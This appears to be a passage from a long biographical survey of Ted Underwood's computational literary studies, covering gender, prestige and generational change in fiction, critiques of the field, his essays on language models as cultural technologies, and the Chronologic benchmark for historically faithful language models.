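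Earlier scholars had noticed parts of the decline, and Gaye Tuchman and Nina Fortin had suggested that men took up novel-writing as it gained status and that women found other careers. The second explanation fits the fact that women's share of other kinds of books grew enormously in the same period. Neither explains why female characters also lost space in novels, even those by women. Men gave female characters between a quarter and a third of the description, while women divided it almost equally between male and female characters, and that gap hardly changed in two centuries.

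The second finding seems to point the other way. For each decade, the researchers drew random groups of 800 male and 800 female characters and trained models to tell them apart. They removed names and words such as "boyhood", which left about 54 words for a typical character. The models were right about 76 percent of the time in the mid-nineteenth century, but only about 66 percent by the early twenty-first. When the researchers tried to predict the author's gender from the same kind of evidence, they reached only 57.4 percent. The ten-point fall is substantial by comparison, though the models still performed well above chance.

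A change in authorship cannot easily explain the fall. Characters in books by men were easier to sort than characters in books by women, so the growing share of male authors before 1950 should have raised accuracy. Some signs of gender were also new, so lower accuracy does not simply mean that gender mattered less. Nineteenth-century novelists tended to give women hearts, minds and private chambers, and men houses and countries. By the middle of the twentieth century, women smiled and laughed while men grinned and chuckled, as they constantly do in Raymond Chandler's detective stories. Differences in descriptions of the body and clothes grew as the older differences faded.

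### Checking the yardstick

These studies all assume that differences in wording correspond to differences people cared about. Underwood tested that assumption in *The Historical Significance of Textual Distances* (2018). He chose 32 categories that librarians use for fiction, such as "War fiction" and "Love stories", and measured how closely the librarians associated each pair.

The measure compares how often two labels occur on the same book with how often they would do so by chance. In a hypothetical example, 2 percent of books carry the first label and 5 percent carry the second, so by chance 0.1 percent would carry both. If 0.4 percent actually do, the labels occur together four times as often as expected by chance, and the score is the logarithm of four.

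Underwood then compared the texts themselves, using 100 books for each category. Distances based on topic models had correlations of 0.33 to 0.38 with the librarians' associations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With predictive models, the correlation was 0.45. For these he trained a model for each category. To compare war fiction with love stories, for instance, he applied each model to the other category's books and checked whether the two models ranked the books in a similar order.

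Time was the main source of error. Librarians had used "Humor" first as a subject heading, for books with an average date of 1925, and later as a genre, for books with an average date of 1990. An unadjusted topic model put the two groups far apart, largely because English had changed in between. Underwood's predictive models put them close together because he had trained each one against a random sample of fiction from the same years. A correlation of 0.45 is only moderate, but the librarians' labels were a rough guide. In 223 of the 496 pairs, no book carried both labels.

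### The book and its reviewers

*Distant Horizons* has chapters on genre, prestige and gender, but it opens with a larger claim that fiction, at least, had moved steadily away from nonfiction for three centuries. In 2012 Underwood had given up the idea that poetry, drama and fiction all did so. Underwood now argued that movements critics usually treat as rivals had all pushed fiction in the same direction, and that one process included both Victorian visual detail and the modernists' abandonment of the all-knowing narrator.

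He also distinguished his research from that of Franco Moretti, the critic who had coined "distant reading" and urged scholars to recover thousands of forgotten books from "the slaughterhouse of literature". Skeptics replied that digital libraries are incomplete too. Underwood agreed, but said that his own aim was to compare samples whose limits he knew. He told the Pittsburgh seminar that HathiTrust, for instance, contains very little pulp fiction. In his view, distant reading does not conflict with close reading, and the real difficulty is that literature departments would have to train people differently.

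Reviewers mostly admired the book. In Post45's *Ted Underwood, Distant Horizons* (2019), the first of two reviewers called it "masterful", though they described its claims as "strong and contentious". The second did not share Underwood's commitments but would "barely change a sentence". In *Quantifying Literature*, Boucher considered the book's answer to the common complaint that distant reading proves what critics already knew, and described Underwood as being on a "pacifist mission" to reconcile statistics with traditional criticism. J. D. Porter, a digital humanities specialist at the University of Pennsylvania who had published his own study of popularity and prestige, reviewed the book in *Criticism* in 2021 under the title *On Not Already Knowing*.

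### Nan Z. Da's objections

In March 2019, soon after the book came out, the literary scholar Nan Z. Da attacked the whole field in *Critical Inquiry*, a leading journal of literary theory. In *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019), she set out to isolate the field's "technical problems, logical fallacies, and conceptual flaws". Jannidis (2019), replying in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, read her central claim as being that quantitative methods cannot produce useful insights about literature. Da argued that these scholars, unlike other professionals who simplify their data, had no economic or mathematical justification for their "drastic reduction" of literary complexity. On April 1, the journal opened an online forum, which it announced as *Computational Literary Studies* (2019).

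Da's targets included Goldstone and Underwood's use of topic models to follow literary scholarship over time. Ben Schmidt had raised the same objection in 2013. Schmidt (2019) pointed out that Goldstone and Underwood had answered it in the article Da was criticizing, and he called her computational evidence "striking in its sloppiness". Underwood's reply in *Critical Inquiry* was more polite. He wrote that most critics of quantitative research had followed Stanley Fish in arguing that numbers cannot produce humanistic meaning, and he gave Da credit for attempting a critique from the inside by trying to show that the mathematics itself failed.

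Her warning about topic models is sound, and Underwood had published evidence for it himself. In his 2018 test, he reported signs that a topic model of a long period represents the middle of that period in finer detail, which would exaggerate differences there. But the objection does not apply to the studies of prestige and gender, because they do not use topic models.

The charge of reduction is harder to settle. The prestige model could not have done so well with authors outside its training data unless word counts held some information about which poets got reviewed. The patterns are therefore not accidental, but a critic may still find them uninteresting. Underwood held in *Distant Horizons* that nobody can know whether a new perspective will be interesting before exploring it.

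Da later explained that she had wanted to expose weak arguments that scholars had no forum to question. The prestige study is a counterexample, because Goldstone had criticized a draft of it. He pointed out that the ranking of individual words in such a model is unstable and that a successful prediction is not a causal explanation. Underwood and Sellers cited his criticism in the published article and agreed with it.

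### Generations of writers

In the prestige study, a volume's predicted chance of review had also followed its author's date of birth more closely than its own date of publication. Underwood, Kevin Kiley, Wenyi Shang and Stephen Vaisey explored what this might mean for literary change in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (2022), published in *Sociological Science*.

They wanted to know whether fiction changes because writers change their habits or because younger writers replace older ones. If writers respond mainly to recent books and events, two novels published in 1950 should both resemble other fiction of that year, even if one author was born in 1880 and the other in 1920. If writers form their habits early and keep them, each novel should instead resemble the work of its author's generation.

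The researchers examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. Of the variation that time could explain, 54.7 percent was better explained by the author's year of birth than by the year of publication. Authors changed during their careers, but much more slowly as they grew older. The "most" in the article's title therefore refers to a slim majority, and writers of every age could still respond considerably to current events.

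The study does not identify the early experiences that shaped each generation, and Underwood and his colleagues noted that such experiences leave few traces in the historical record. If they are right, a historian who explains a new style by the debates of the year it appeared may often be looking at a period decades too late, because many of the writers who used it had formed their habits when they were young.

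## Language models and his present position, from 2021

Each predictive model in *Distant Horizons* learned a single judgment about books, whereas language models learn from everything in their training text. By 2021 Underwood was arguing that historians could use language models in much the same way to compare the perspectives of different groups and periods. He has developed that view in essays and blog posts and tested it in two studies of how well language models imitate writing from the past.

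### Models of culture

Underwood wrote *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture* in late 2021 for a forum on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that large language models pose social risks and have no access to meaning, because meaning passes between individuals who intend to communicate. Underwood agreed about the risks but not about meaning. He replied that historians constantly find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs, genres and ruins, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose.

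In one of his examples, people experimenting with early image generators had discovered that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request gave the picture a consistent, cartoonish look. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and many screenshots on the web carry its name in their captions. The phrase got its effect from this collective habit, which nobody had planned. Underwood concluded that such systems are better understood as models of culture than as models of intelligence.

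A company that runs a search engine needs one picture of the world that most of its users can accept. Historians can instead compare several biased models, as Underwood had done with genre, but few universities could afford to train many large ones. He therefore suggested a single model that could link each statement it generated to a date, nationality or place of publication.

The argument works better for genres than for conversation, where people care what a speaker intends. Underwood dealt with part of this difficulty in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023). He credited Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault with understanding language models long before the models existed, because both had described writing as the product of a shared system of language. But he noted that if authors were as dead as Barthes had claimed, predicting the next word would have been enough. GPT-3 simply continued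 whatever text it received, and to turn it into ChatGPT, OpenAI had to train it to distinguish its own words from the user's and to treat the user's words as instructions.

A year later, in *Should artificial intelligence be person-shaped?* (2024), Underwood admitted he used to insist on the term "machine learning" because questions about personhood seemed a distraction. He was inclined to prefer Apple's impersonal software to the expressive voice OpenAI had just demonstrated. However, he thought Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, had a good argument for giving a model a personality: it reminds users they are dealing with a fallible source with its own leanings. A neutral interface can also conceal an agenda. Underwood left the question open, and added that critics have long regarded human authors' personalities as a kind of mask.

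### The argument against superintelligence

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans described large AI models in *Science* as cultural technologies, tools that store, transmit or reorganize what people have made and learned, as writing and printing do. Underwood took up the term in *A more interesting upside of AI*, a July 2025 post about why the subject depressed his friends. He thought they had heard plenty about the dangers but only one hope, that a superintelligence would replace human agency. He was unsure what people would get to do in that future.

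He also found it politically implausible. It assumes that people will agree to leave decisions to whatever is smartest, an idea that has appealed to intellectuals since Plato but that they have never put into practice. He thinks disagreement is useful, and his example is the panels of scientists who review grant applications for the National Science Foundation. If one group automated the panels, its system would develop blind spots and eventually need outside criticism. Another AI might supply this, but only if somebody independent built or controlled it. Important tasks therefore need "legal persons who can't edit or delete each other", and he doubted that societies would extend legal personhood to software that anyone can copy and paste.

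He hopes instead for a way to "map and edit culture". Writing allowed people to step back from speech and rearrange it, which eventually produced the index, the novel and the scientific paper. He argues that generative AI lets people do something similar with styles, genres and habits of thought. The image generator Midjourney already lets users define a new visual style by choosing between pairs of pictures, then adjust its strength. Underwood imagines doing this with ways of reasoning, using models trained on different periods and languages as points of reference. He accepts that propagandists could use the same power, and he does not try to show that the benefits of AI outweigh its harms. In 2021 he compared language models to movable type, whose consequences included centuries of religious war.

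Companies now offer language models as agents, which receive a goal and then choose and carry out the steps themselves. This weakens the comparison with writing, because a book does nothing until somebody reads it. Underwood's closest answer is his point about legal persons, which he meant to hold "however smart" a system gets. An agent may be able to do everything a reviewer does and still not be an independent check on the people who control it. That is a good reason to keep people in authority, but it does not show that they will stay there. A company can let an agent hire, buy and negotiate in its name even if the agent is not a legal person. Underwood also relied on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is unlikely to far exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks. Rapid progress weakens that forecast, but not the argument about independent critics.

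These views have made him better known outside literary studies. *Business Insider* published a profile of him in December 2023, which the university announced as *America's greatest AI visionary is... an English professor at Illinois* (2023). The announcement credited him with "one of the strongest, most compelling cases" for the value of AI. The headline overstates his enthusiasm. In a post on whether AI makes people overconfident, he estimated that a chatbot's advice had saved him several days on one project but lost him at least a day to bugs and mistakes. When OpenAI announced its largest education deal in February 2025, he told *Ars Technica* that AI could be really useful to students and faculty. But he said that if universities handed reasoning and writing over to private firms, "we may find that we've outsourced our whole raison-d'être" (quoted in Illinois in the News, 2025).

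He wants humanists to help shape the technology. In an October 2024 talk, "Why AI Needs the Humanities as a Partner", he argued that AI researchers know they need guidance, because their tools are in effect models of culture and cannot solve some important problems without a model of cultural pluralism. *The Impact of Language Models on the Humanities, and Vice-Versa*, his 2025 comment for *Nature Computational Science*, describes humanists who are trying to steer language models toward "a more flexible, contextual representation of written culture".

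### Writing as if it were 1914

Language models can serve as maps of past cultures only if they keep the present out. Underwood examined how hard that is in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), written with Laura K. Nelson, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, and Matthew Wilkens, an information scientist at Cornell. They were interested in questions that historians cannot settle by observation, such as whether the "New Woman" novels changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. In principle, a researcher could train one model with those novels and another without them, then compare what the two models write about marriage. The experiment would be worthless if both models brought in attitudes from the twenty-first century.

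Prompting, which means describing the task and supplying examples without changing the model, takes the fewest resources. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They judged the results using a smaller model they had trained to estimate when a text was published. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, which HathiTrust's research center had provided.

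They then compared the estimated dates of each model's continuations with those of authentic passages, using a measure on which zero means that the two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and did no better with twenty, scoring 0.350. The estimated dates of its prose peaked in the twenty-first century.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen texts, worked much better. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, slightly closer to the authentic passages than GPT-1914. But the automated judge was trained only to estimate dates, so it could miss an anachronistic idea in a passage written in a convincing style.

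For a harder test, the researchers chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One encyclopedia entry described Alsace, then part of Germany, and another described beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus before they knew it was a vitamin deficiency. For each passage, they wrote a question it could answer. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of these question-and-passage pairs at a time, at a total cost of $29.50.

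Three experts first judged answers one at a time and found 48 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, 64 percent of GPT-4o's and 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's. They found the task very difficult because they often had to look up what people knew in 1914 or decide how ethnocentric a plausible answer should be. The researchers therefore showed new experts four unlabeled answers to each question and asked them to pick the authentic one. The experts chose the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent. If the experts had been unable to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the real passages, each would have received about 43 percent of the choices.

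Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require pretraining a model from scratch on period prose alone. They had stronger evidence that fine-tuning fell short than that pretraining would succeed. GPT-1914 was free of later ideas, but it was too small to write coherently, and the human judges never compared it with the other models. They also pointed out that some anachronism may be unavoidable, because no writer of 1914 ever spoke with a questioner from 2025.

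### Chronologic

The experts' difficulties had shown the need for a better test, and a larger team released one in September 2026. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The team avoided famous authors, whose books commercial models might have memorized, and looked for works with neglected perspectives, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo. To check for memorization, they removed obscure names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to supply them. The models failed in all 240 attempts.

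Each question comes with a description of its context. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and the model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, a physician and nationalist historian, might have done in 1922. Basu's own answer was that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. The wrong answers include a passage from a British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay with a decisive role. Both passages are authentic, so period style alone does not distinguish them. Other questions ask about things people could not yet have known. One asks for the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook. A model should reply that it has insufficient information, because the device did not exist until the 1940s.

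The team scored models in two ways. One, likelihood scoring, compares the probability a model assigns to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones, and doesn't require the model to write anything. Talkie-1930 scored highest on this test. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its training text stops at 1930. Its developers released it in April 2026, when it was the largest model of its kind, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026).

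Talkie-1930 gave the authentic answer the highest probability on 24.9 percent of questions that ask for a short passage suited to a context. A model of the same size trained on web text did so on 13.6 percent, and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B on only 8.8 percent. Modern models tend to assign higher probability to modern wording, even when it is wrong. The difference between the two models of equal size is good evidence that training on period text helps, though 24.9 percent is still low.

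In free generation, models write their own answers, and another model judges them. For 520 of the simpler questions, the judge decided only whether an answer was at least as good as the authentic one. For the other 346, it compared each answer in pairs with all the authentic and wrong answers to that question. The team converted the results into a strength for each answer, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. The difference between two answers' strengths gives the probability that one beats the other, using the same formula that Underwood's genre models used to turn scores into probabilities.

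One question was what an American military engineer of 1861 would have said about the use of large smooth-bore guns, now that rifled guns existed. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, and the weaker of two authentic answers had a strength of 1.40. The difference of 3.05 gives the authentic answer about a 95 percent chance of beating GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had written that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which probably counted against it because an engineer in 1861 could not be sure that rifled guns would prevail.

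Finally, the team converted the strengths into scores and set the scale so that authentic answers, tested as if a model had written them, average 90. GPT-4o's answer about the guns scored 16.

The table below shows the main results for free generation. "Generation" covers short passages and dialogue for fictional characters. "Date fidelity" compares the apparent dates of a model's answers with those of authentic prose. The best possible score in every column is 100.

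| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Generation | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, tuned to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

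Commercial models did far better than Talkie-1930 when they had to write. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 greatly improved its period style but made it worse at filling gaps. It gained about ten points in generation, just short of the eleven the team treats as significant.

Underwood and colleagues tested whether models use the descriptions of context by giving GPT-5.4 the same questions with the wrong descriptions. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, while its scores on the other two kinds of question fell by six or seven points. The model was therefore adjusting its answers to the specified writer, especially where the writer's position mattered most.

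The best models still write pastiche, putting "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where the words do not belong and making female characters exaggeratedly pious. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are better at detecting such faults than at avoiding them. When the team paired these models' low-scoring answers with authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71 to 84 percent of the time.

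The results considerably change the 2025 conclusion. Prompting GPT-4o had failed to produce period style, but GPT-6 Astra, asked to write something from 1884, usually comes within four years of that date. The team now suspects that the first plausible historical chatbots will come from models that reason about the difference between past and present, rather than from models without knowledge of the present.

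Training on period text is still valuable. Talkie-1930 is small and seems not to have learned to follow instructions well, yet it beat both GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in generation. Nobody has yet tested a historical model as large and well trained as GPT-5.6. Likelihood scoring also matters more than generation for the research Underwood wants to do. With a good enough historical model, a scholar could measure how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, nationality or genre in the description given to the model. A chatbot that can write one convincing answer does not provide this measurement, and no model has yet scored well enough on likelihood to support it.

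The scores should be interpreted with some caution. Underwood and colleagues asked six people to choose between pairs of answers, and found that a ten-point lead in generation scores adds only about five percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model. By that rule, a reader would prefer GPT-5.6 to Talkie-1930 roughly 70 percent of the time. The judges were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the team could not fairly test Anthropic's own models. About two-thirds of the questions concern the years after 1880, and published writing mostly records the experience of elites, so the test is weak evidence of what an ordinary person thought in 1850.

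### Funding, colleagues and present post

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, supports this research through its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute, with an $800,000 award shared among four universities. Underwood is the first author of *Chronologic* and its contact for other researchers. Nelson and Wilkens joined him again, as did Wenyi Shang, a co-author of the study of literary generations, who is now at the University of Missouri. The other three team members, Ziliang Qiu, Sarah Griebel and Edwin Roland, are at Illinois.

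Underwood remains a professor of information sciences and English. The English department's website also lists him as associate dean for academic affairs in the iSchool, but that is out of date. Emily Knox became interim associate dean in February 2020, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *New administrative roles for Knox and Pintar* (2020), and Underwood took over sometime later. He held the office in April 2023, when the school published an interview with him, *Should educators worry about ChatGPT?* (2023). By July, Catherine Blake held it, according to the school's *Blake named associate dean for academic affairs* (2023). In September 2026 the iSchool's *School Directory* listed Underwood only as "Professor" and Brandon Batzloff as interim associate dean.
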